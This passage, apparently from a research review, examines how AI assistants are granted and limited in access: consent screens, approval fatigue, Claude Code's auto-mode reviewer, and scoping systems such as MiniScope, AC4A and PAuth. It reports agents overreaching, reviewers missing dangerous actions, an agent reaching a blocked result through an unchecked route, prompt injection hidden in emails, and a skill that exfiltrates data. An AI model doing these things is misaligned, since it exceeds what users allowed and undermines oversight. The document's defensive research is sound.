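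The assistant was imaginary, so participants' choices had no consequences for them. Still, if their real preferences vary in the same way, a consent screen with a single setting for location, or for a whole mailbox, can't record them. People may sense this limitation. Salerno and colleagues point out that in Yan's experiment on permission policies, participants who could set rules in advance mostly chose "ask".

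What an assistant can infer about a user is especially hard to describe in advance because it depends on combinations of sources. Five connected sources can combine in 26 ways, counting every group of two or more. Ten can combine in 1,013 ways, and the tenth source alone adds 511 of them. Most of these combinations reveal nothing interesting, but to warn about the ones that do, the consent screen for the tenth source would have to take the other nine into account. Amazon has no information about the user's mailbox when it designs its consent screen. The assistant's maker is better placed to warn users because it knows which accounts are already connected, but it can't know what next month's emails will contain.

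| What the user may not grasp | What a screen could tell them at the start | What it would have to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the assistant can reach | The accounts, and how many years of records they hold | The contents of messages that have not yet arrived |
| What it can infer | An example or two drawn from the user's own data | Conclusions that depend on accounts connected later |
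| What it may do | The most serious results, such as giving out an address | Every use of a general power to send messages |
| How long the permission lasts | An end date, and whether work continues with the app closed | Whether the user will still want it, or remember it, in a year |

Open-ended consent can be reasonable, and people often give it to each other. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Someone who leaves keys with a neighbor doesn't need to tell them not to invite strangers over, because both already understand that. Robb relied on the same kind of shared understanding when he assumed that Muse would check before arranging a visit. The comparison suggests that open-ended consent is tolerable when a helper can recognize which decisions the user would want to make personally. Muse did not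 recognize that arranging a visit was one of them.

Clearer consent screens are therefore worth having, mainly to explain the few uses that could do serious harm and how long access lasts. They can't do much about what the assistant can infer from the data, or about uses that nobody foresaw at the time of consent. For those, the user needs information later, either from a log or reminder of an old grant, or from a question before the assistant does something that matters. After the buyer had left, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He could hardly have thought of that rule before he knew that Muse would arrange one.

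## Who should approve each use: the user, a standing rule or a model?

Robb's new rule about pickups replaced his earlier "Allow Always" setting for Marketplace messages. With standing rules like these, the user decides in advance. An assistant can instead ask the user to approve each action, or have a second model allow the actions it judges safe. Commercial products mix these methods, and Michael and Roesner found that the products often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and a model's review that users can't inspect.

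### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan compared the three methods in August 2026. In an online experiment, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised an assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read recent bank transactions.

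One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For another 44, a model had judged each action beforehand, letting eight run and passing the other ten to the user. The remaining 35 people began by setting rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

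| | User approves every action | Model passes doubtful actions to the user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules let through about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions than people who approved everything. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. The gap between rules and model review was smaller and no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The necessary actions nearly always went through in all three groups. Rules cut the number of prompts by 40% but did not reliably save time, because people also had to write the rules.

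Most of the rules left the decision to the user each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under their "ask" rules, they reviewed 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so about 90% of the overreach actions that went through had a person's approval at the time.

Rule-writers' high approval rate is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided every request themselves and 46% in the group with a model. Part of the gap may arise because people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to decide. But this can't explain the whole gap. The assistant read the bank transactions of 17 of the 35 rule-writers (49%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who decided every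 request (35%). The 35 rule-writers include ten whose "never" rule stopped the assistant. Perhaps people relaxed because they had already set rules, but Yan did not test this. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so users may not notice when a method protects them less.

Approving an overreach action is sometimes reasonable. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many real users would welcome the call. But people also contradicted their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, they had judged two examples from each category. Rule-writers later faced 56 prompts about overreach that they had said the assistant should never commit, and they approved 24.

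Broad categories made firm rules difficult. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, while "always allow spending" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Private information was a simpler case, because "never" would not have blocked any of the day's work. Still, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". This was reasonable because they did not know what the day would involve, but it postponed the decision to a moment when they tended to say yes.

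The experiment has several weaknesses. It had a single author and used a scripted session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or mail at stake. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group only. The extra recruits did not create the result, because the gap between rules and full approval was 25 points among the original participants. However, only 16 of those participants had written rules.

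The experiment also provides little evidence about models that decide alone. The model happened to send all seven overreach actions to the user for approval, so any overreach in that group went through because a person approved it. If the software had blocked whatever the model doubted, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions, including the airport ride. A less careful model would have let some overreach run without prompting the user.

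A real product must also determine which actions a rule covers. Yan had a model sort 120 software tools into categories using their descriptions, and compared the results with labels from three people. A simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. But even a rule in the user's own words may depend on how a model interprets it.

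### What repetition does to approval

Having the user approve each use worked best in Yan's experiment, but few people would want to do that all day for months. As prompts accumulate, people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. For a stricter test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5%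 of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own mailbox might be more careful. Yan's participants, who also had nothing at stake, denied about 60% of the overreach when every action needed their approval. However, seven of their 18 prompts concerned overreach, while each tester faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real use is closer to the testers' situation, in which almost every prompt should be approved.

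Many people eventually stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary.

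That may be partly right, but an interruption is not necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrusted the tool may also have stopped using it, so that the remaining experienced users were the more trusting ones. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and can act in time, which Summer Yue could not do from her phone.

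Frequent prompts also lead people to write careless rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. By contrast, Yan's participants, who were new to the task, mostly wrote rules that decided too little. The two groups differ in many ways, but an "ask" rule that produces dozens of prompts a day gives its owner a strong reason to change it to "allow".

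### A model in place of the user

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 to address approval fatigue, and in August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it has since become the default on every plan. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, so it now affects people who never write code.

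Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do edits to files within the current project.
2. The reviewing model considers most other actions, including commands, web requests and the use of outside services. It sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a yes. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.
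3. The reviewer makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still objects, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 planted commands shown to the testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943. An extra prompt therefore adds almost nothing when the person answering it has stopped paying attention. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and profits when people leave agents running for longer, but the gap between the reviewer and the testers is too large for a modest bias to explain.

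The reviewer did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real mistakes, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more missed mistakes in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

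In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer could easily have made the same mistake in Robb's case, by seeing "Allow Always" next to Marketplace messages and deciding that he had agreed to a pickup. Anthropic says that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

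*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted target or extent is not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files. Even among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

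Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. Since April, Anthropic has also cut the share of artificial attacks that the reviewer misses from 12% to 7%, with help from the safety firm Apollo Research. But ambiguous requests are normal for a personal assistant. "Deal with my inbox" is almost as ambiguous as the requests in AmPermBench.

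Even a better reviewer can't stop file edits that are never sent to it for review. An agent can reach a blocked result through an action that the check doesn't cover, as Gemini did in Google's coding tool, and an agent can do this without meaning to evade anything. An assistant that must ask before sending email could put the same text in a calendar invitation if its maker had exempted invitations as harmless. Auto mode's exemption for reading would also be risky in a mail assistant, where reading the wrong message is itself a breach of privacy.

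### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode applies much the same standards to everyone, but people differ in what they are willing to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues also tried to predict what each of their 203 participants would let the imaginary assistant share. Their predictor gave a language model a person's past decisions and facts such as their age group and trust in AI. It also used the choices of people with similar histories, as shopping recommendations often do.

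The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Without a person's history it was right 66.9% of the time, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised that to 77.7%. These figures cover 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, all of them "always share" or "never share" answers. The test left out answers that applied to one occasion only, which made up more than half of the total. Those may well be harder to predict, since the people who gave them wanted to decide again next time.

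Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. People had agreed to share in 69% of the tested decisions, so a program that always approved sharing would have been more accurate than the predictor was without history. But it would have shared everything that people wanted to keep private, whereas the predictor shared 31% of it.

With a full history, the predictor wrongly shared 15.2% of what people wanted to withhold and wrongly refused 14.8% of what they wanted to share. If an assistant made 20 such decisions a day, in the same proportions as in the study, the user would want to refuse about six and allow the other 14.

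| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data shared against the user's wishes | About 1 | About 340 |
| Data withheld although the user would have shared it | About 2 | About 750 |

The user would notice many of the wrong refusals, because tasks would stall, but might never learn about the wrong disclosures. Errors also add up within a task. If it needs five decisions and the errors are independent, the predictor gets all five right only 45% of the time.

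The predictor's errors were unevenly spread across people and types of data. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of the participants, but was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and hardly at all in others. It made no mistakes on hobbies and fitness goals, but was right on only 59% of decisions about payment details. Most of its payment errors were refusals, which are safer than sharing too much. It was most likely to share too much in the social domain, where it released 23% of what people wanted to withhold.

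A maker could let the predictor decide only when it is confident. Wu and colleagues found that this raised its accuracy to 94.4% but covered only 26% of decisions. Of the 20 daily decisions, the predictor would make about five, with a mistake every three or four days, and leave the other 15 to the user. The user would still get many of the prompts that the predictor was supposed to remove.

Even a model that perfectly predicted its user's choices would copy the user's mistakes. Wu and colleagues had an imaginary assistant request data it didn't need. When participants believed this data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on those choices would learn to share unnecessary data, and the user wouldn't have the moment of doubt that a permission prompt might cause.

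A new user has no history to learn from, and a questionnaire would be a poor substitute. *PrivacySIM* had nine models predict the privacy choices of 1,000 people, including 200 of Wu's participants, from their background, experience with AI and stated attitudes. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, though this test was harder than Wu's because most questions had four or five options instead of two. Stated attitudes were often not the best guide to what people chose. An assistant would therefore have to learn from real decisions, so users would face the most prompts when they are new and know the assistant least.

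### Dividing the decisions

Each method draws on information that the others lack. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an assistant to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. A model can't reliably work this out, and the user probably wouldn't have written a rule about reunions.

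Janus is a system for testing ways to involve the user in approval decisions. Brigham and colleagues built six designs and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model can reduce the user's mental effort. No design was best in every situation, and user fatigue had to be taken into account. Since no real people took part, the results depend on how well the simulated users imitate human habits such as clicking "yes" without reading.

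One of the designs turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on a pattern of approvals. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that person while still asking about new recipients. For actions the user can reverse, the assistant could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels.

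The evidence also favors asking people about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. An assistant could present a plan for a whole trip, including the cost, the people it will contact and the accounts it will use, instead of asking about each step. The user could approve the plan once, and a reviewing model could check that each action stays within it.

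### What approval can't make up for

Yan's simulated day shows that approval is the wrong safeguard for data an assistant doesn't need. The assistant tried to read the bank transactions and private messages of each of the 113 participants, 226 attempts in all. Across the three groups, 97 attempts succeeded, almost all because someone clicked "allow". None of the 11 necessary actions required either source. Without access to either, the assistant would have failed all 226 times and still done everything its user asked, with no need for prompts, rules or a reviewing model.

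The lounge pass is different, because the assistant needed to be able to pay for the airport ride and could use the same power to buy the pass. Taking away that power would have stopped the task. So approval is most useful for powers that a task needs but an assistant could misuse. Even there, a spending limit set by the payment service would block some unwanted purchases more reliably than a tired user would.

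Approval also doesn't reduce the harm from an action that gets through. A reviewer that catches 89 of 100 dangerous actions still lets 11 run, and the damage those 11 can do depends on what the assistant has access to. The user may suffer some embarrassment if the assistant can only read a calendar, but a single action could be a disaster if it can transfer savings. Approval doesn't stop a thief who has copied the access token, either.

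Permission prompts are also poorly suited to controlling what an assistant reads. Users often don't know what a message contains when they decide whether the assistant may open it, and they can't undo the disclosure to the assistant's maker afterwards. When the user is asleep and can't answer a prompt, a rule or a model has to decide.

Narrower access makes the remaining approvals work better because the user can give each one more attention. An assistant that can't reach the user's bank account, for example, never has to ask about it. Broad access creates more decisions that need care, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts let through about 95% of the dangerous commands.

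## Can access be fitted to each task without stopping the work?

Limiting an assistant to the data a task needs requires a list of that data. Few people would write one for a small task, so researchers are trying to have software generate the list from the user's request.

Suppose that on Saturday, December 5, a user types: "Move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon, and tell Maya I can't make lunch that day." The clinic handles changes by text message. An assistant set up in the usual way would already hold lasting access to the user's whole mailbox and calendar. To fit the access to the request instead, the software around the model would go through seven steps:

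1. It reads the request and keeps the user's words apart from any text the assistant comes across later.
2. It predicts the operations the job needs: look up the appointment, text the clinic, change the calendar entry and email Maya.
3. It finds the smallest set of permissions that covers those operations. None of them involves reading or deleting mail.
4. It asks the user to approve anything new and issues a credential that expires soon, perhaps after half an hour.
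5. It checks every call the assistant makes against that credential. The check runs outside the model, so a hostile message that fools the model can't switch it off.
6. If the work turns out to need something else, it asks for that permission alone.
7. Once the clinic has confirmed and Maya knows, it revokes everything.

The last step is hard because the clinic may not answer until Monday, long after a half-hour credential has expired. The software would have to keep a narrow permission active, such as reading replies from the clinic's number, or the assistant could not check whether the clinic accepted the new time.

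How far the software can narrow the mail and calendar permissions depends on what each service can enforce:

| Mail and calendar grant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Full access to both | The assistant reads, forwards or permanently deletes any email, or changes any event |
| Google's narrower scopes for editing events and sending mail | It changes any event, or emails anyone |
| Read December 7 to 11, change events on the 8th and 10th, email only Maya | It changes other events on those two days, or sends Maya something private |
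| Move this one event to Thursday afternoon, send Maya one message about lunch | It picks an awkward time or words the message badly |

### Choosing from the scopes a service already offers

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the third step using scopes that services already publish. Their program uses each service's documentation to work out which kinds of call each scope allows. It ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more.

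Picking the lowest-ranking scope for each call doesn't always give the least access overall. Google Calendar has 37 kinds of call, and for 24 of them the ranking offers more than one way to get permission. Suppose the dentist task needs to read an event and move it. Scope A allows reading and three other kinds of call, scope B allows moving and three different ones, and scope C allows both and three more. Picking the lowest-ranking scope for each call gives A and B, which together allow eight kinds of call, while C alone would cover the task and allow only five.

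MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimization problem in which the solution must consist of whole numbers, here zeros and ones:

minimize the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s

Here x(s) is 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. For every call in the assistant's plan, the grant must include at least one scope that allows it. A scope's weight is the number of kinds of call it allows, so A and B have a combined weight of 8 and C has a weight of 5. If the plan changes, the program keeps the scopes the user has already granted and finds the addition with the lowest total weight.

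MiniScope measures a scope's breadth by how many kinds of call it allows, ignoring how much data each one exposes. Google has one scope for reading calendar events in general and another for reading only events on calendars the user owns. The second allows more kinds of call, so MiniScope ranks it as broader, although most users would probably consider it more private. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure, but someone then has to decide how to weigh access to a colleague's calendar against additional kinds of call.

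MiniScope also keeps the real OAuth token away from the assistant. The assistant gets a substitute that works only through MiniScope, which checks each call and attaches the real token if the user's permissions cover it. The user can allow a new permission once, until the conversation ends, or always.

In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a much broader Gmail permission, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse. If the email instead told the assistant to send the reply to a stranger, the existing permission to send would cover it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop this kind of attack.

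The tests used invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Leading commercial models that chose the permissions themselves found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The solver's answers are optimal by definition, because the measure it minimizes is also the standard for judging answers. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, which still left many prompts.

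### Limiting which data a permission covers

Google's scopes can't grant access to Tuesday's appointments without also granting access to the rest of the year's. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) has each application arrange its data as a tree, so that a calendar branches into years, months and days. A permission pairs a branch with an action such as "read" or "write". Permission to read December 2026 covers every day in that month.

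When the assistant makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts the ones the assistant holds. It allows the call only if nothing is left. Suppose the assistant may read calendar events from December 7 to 11 and asks for all events from the 10th to the 17th to look for a free afternoon. That leaves the 12th to the 17th, so AC4A denies the call and can show the user exactly which permissions are missing.

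This limit can still be too broad. In Sharma and Grossman's calendar example, "write" includes deleting, so an assistant allowed to move Tuesday's dentist appointment could also delete everything else that day. A calendar company could add a finer branch or a separate action for moving events, but each addition takes work and can contain mistakes. If the company's code lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit.

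AC4A also works for an assistant that uses a browser, where OAuth scopes don't help. A file for each website lists which permission each part of a page requires, and AC4A hides any part the assistant isn't permitted to see. But parts missing from the file stay visible, so someone has to update it as the site changes.

An assistant that is denied access can ask the user, look for another way, or propose a permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, YOLO, the software grants the missing permission and lets the assistant try again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond the record it leaves. They demonstrate AC4A with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, which shows that the design can work but not how often it would interrupt ordinary users.

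### Authorizing one exact action

Permission to email Maya still doesn't limit what the assistant tells her. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension of OAuth, lets an app include details such as an amount or a recipient when it asks for permission. According to Sharma and colleagues, every detail must be known when the user gives permission, and each call needs its own authorization. That would work for the message to Maya, whose address the user has. But nobody knows the new time for the calendar change until the clinic replies, so the user would have to come back and approve that change separately.

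PAuth, the system Sharma and colleagues built, treats the user's request as the authorization. The user signs the text, and every service involved receives a copy. Each service uses its own language model to translate the request into a short program, and ordinary code then extracts the call that the service should expect. The service carries out that call if the assistant makes it, and asks the user about any other.

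Some expected values depend on another service's answer. In PAuth, a service signs each answer together with a record of how it arose. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, and Citi reports $1,200, Chase can verify Citi's signature and do the division itself. It accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, but it asks the user about a payment of $301 or any payment to someone else.

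Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 calls that strayed from those tasks. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through without a question to the user. The other 29 left out details, such as which chat channels a new colleague should join. After the researchers added the details, all 100 went through. PAuth stopped all 634 stray calls to ask the user about them, so the protection still depends on the user's answers.

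The dentist request is more like the 29 than the 71. "Thursday afternoon" is not an exact time, and a model would write the message to Maya, so no service could predict its wording. PAuth would probably prompt the user about both unless the user supplied the details first. It also sends the whole request to every service involved, so the company that carries the text message would learn about the lunch with Maya. Sharma and colleagues accept this disclosure because a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't received.

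### When the clinic's number is in an old email

Now suppose the calendar entry says only "Dentist" and the address book has no number for the clinic. The number is at the bottom of an email from 2024. The predicted operations didn't include reading mail, so the assistant has to ask for more access.

MiniScope would offer the smallest Gmail scope that lets the assistant search for and open a message. That scope covers the whole mailbox, so the user would have to give the assistant access to years of mail to get one phone number, though only for the session. AC4A could grant narrower access if the mail service arranged messages by sender, but the assistant may not know which address the clinic writes from. A searchable picker like the one Roesner and colleagues designed for phones would give the assistant only the email the user tapped.

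PAuth can handle an address or number that the assistant has to find in a file, but it can't predict what the assistant will find, so the phone service would ask the user before sending the text. Alternatively, the assistant could look up the number first and rewrite the request with the number highlighted for the user to confirm. Both methods protect against an assistant that secretly texts someone else, but neither checks that the number belongs to the clinic. If a scammer had emailed to say that the clinic's number had changed, the user might well confirm the false one. The harm would be small for a dentist appointment, but the same trick with a supplier's bank details could be expensive.

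### Permissions that grow and shrink during the work

A programmer's requests raise the same problem more often. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, one request needs only read access to a single project, the next needs permission to change its code, and a third may involve another project.

Under a proposal called elastic least privilege, the assistant starts with a small set of permissions. It can take out short leases on others, up to a limit its owner sets. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions use more of it. The assistant can see how much each permission uses, and can save budget by returning those it no longer needs.

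In a simulated build repair, the assistant leases permission to read the code and adds permission to change it six minutes later. It returns both after another six minutes, having spent 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units. Parkinson and colleagues chose the prices as illustrations and used a scripted assistant, so the simulation doesn't show whether a real model would respond to prices.

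When a lease ends, the assistant still retains what it has read, so the system records what kinds of data the session has accessed and applies Meta's Rule of Two to that record. In a simulated attack, a hostile message leads the assistant to open eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each. The system blocks it from publishing anything, even after all eight leases have ended.

Applied strictly, this rule would also block the dentist request. Once the assistant has searched the mailbox, its session contains both private data and emails from strangers, so the rule bars it from texting the clinic. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve a single exception or have a trusted step pass a cleaned result to a new session. For the dentist request, that step could pass on only the digits of the phone number, so the new session couldn't follow instructions hidden in the email.

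Narrow grants for single tasks can still add up to broad access. An assistant that opens five emails for each of 20 tasks a day reads 36,500 in a year, and may retain what they contained. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for AI agents and named limiting this kind of accumulation as one of two main unsolved problems.

### How much access does task scoping remove?

The most direct measurement comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026), which used 600 invented office requests from six departments of an imaginary company. Each request came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests to predict the permissions from the text, and tested it on the other 100.

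Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it was, so an agent holding all 15 would score 31. Fixed limits for each department reduced that score by 27.9%, and adding the model's prediction for each task brought the reduction to 84.4%. That left a little under 5 points per task, of which about half a point was for permissions the task didn't need.

But 23 of the 100 tasks were left without at least one permission they needed. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Noyan didn't run any agents, so the other 77 tasks count as completed only in the sense that their grants covered everything on the list. The 84.4% includes needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, and it is measured against an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task.

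Before the test, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use must give too little access on fewer than 10% of tasks, and that its share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, must be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given six examples instead of being trained, gave too little access on only 11% of tasks at its usual setting, but it granted about twice as much unneeded access as the small model.

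An assistant that can request more access wouldn't have to abandon the 23 tasks. At 20 tasks a day, its user would get an extra request on four or five of them. Most of those requests would be legitimate, because the software had underestimated the access needed. They would still add to approval fatigue, and a request prompted by a hostile email would look the same.

All 600 requests were also legitimate, so the test doesn't show how the system would cope with an attack. The model predicts permissions from the description of the task, and Noyan warns that it will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with that description. An attacker can't tamper with the dentist request at that stage, because the user types it. A task that starts automatically when an email arrives is riskier, because a stranger may have written part of the description.

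### Sometimes there is no smallest permission set

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the assistant needs to read one event on the user's own calendar. One permission lets it read every calendar the user can see, and another lets it read and change only the user's own. Either would be enough, but each allows something the other doesn't, so which is smaller depends on whether the user worries more about snooping or about damage.

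In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish to measure how often a task has no single smallest grant. This was true of 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft mail, files and calendars. The figure for Google was 3.2%, probably because its permissions divide each service more finely. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the figures don't show how often real requests run into the problem.

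Permissions that allow the same task can differ widely in what else they allow. An app can use either of two permissions to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. One allows 286 kinds of call in ten services, including some that change data. The other allows only reading, but it covers 565 kinds of call in 27 services.

A solver such as MiniScope will still return one answer, chosen by its formula for ranking grants, and the user may never learn that there was an alternative. Xu compared such pairs on four measures: how many operations each grant allowed, how many of those changed data, how many services it reached, and how much administrative power it carried. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, which grant was smaller depended on the measure.

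Leading models are good at avoiding plainly excessive grants but less good at choosing among the rest. Xu gave six of them 1,708 choices between grants of different sizes. In 99.0% of cases, they picked a grant that contained no smaller grant sufficient for the task, but in 22.1%, another option matched or beat their choice on all four measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. In the calendar example, the user could choose between "see all calendars" and "change your own", which is clearer than what most consent screens offer.

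### Assistants that reach for a stronger tool

Fitting access to a task also depends on the assistant planning to use tools no more powerful than the task requires. If it plans to use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do, MiniScope will find the smallest permission that the powerful tool needs.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, shopping and file tasks that either a narrow or a broad option could accomplish. In one test, the models had to choose a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions for a type of work, and they failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time. In another, they were given a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within it, and they failed 45.2% to 66.6% of the time.

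Several features of the test push these rates up. A model also failed if it did nothing, which accounted for more than a third of GPT-5.4's failures with tools. In the tool test, any tool outside the expected set counted as excessive, even if it was harmless. Nobody told the models how powerful each option was or asked them to prefer weaker ones. The best models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

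In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried supplying the missing information. They reused Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, bypassing all the checks. Each ordinary tool fails the first time with a temporary error and works if the agent tries again, while the powerful tools always work.

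The researchers ran eight models with and without a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut by up to 19.3 percentage points the share of scenarios in which a model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Labels in the same format that gave response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the content of the labels. But on most models the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. After each ordinary tool had failed once, the models often turned to a powerful one instead of trying again.

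Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the most successful combination, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforced limits but can't replace them. If the texting service fails temporarily, the dentist's assistant might try a more powerful tool, but only if it has access to one.

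Sometimes the excess comes from an add-on. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond what a user's request allowed or required. One skill was supposed to chart how long its user had worked without interruption. Its instructions also directed the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them out.

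SkillScope judged whether an action was excessive by checking whether the request permitted it, then removing the action and checking whether the task still succeeded. It could also rewrite a skill so that the action ran only when a request called for it. Rewriting skills this way cut the excessive actions in its tests by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still worked. The method suits skills because someone can test them before release, but a general assistant gets new requests all day and can't test each one in advance.

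### Standing permission for some tasks, brief access for others

Going through all seven steps for every request would be wasteful if most requests could do little harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes grading permissions by the stakes. An agent could hold standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

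The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, developed the framework for networks of agents that hire one another, and they haven't tested it. Some of its rules also apply to a personal assistant. For example, an agent that passes part of a job to another should hand over only the permissions for that part. If the dentist's assistant used a separate agent to write to Maya, that agent wouldn't need to see the calendar.

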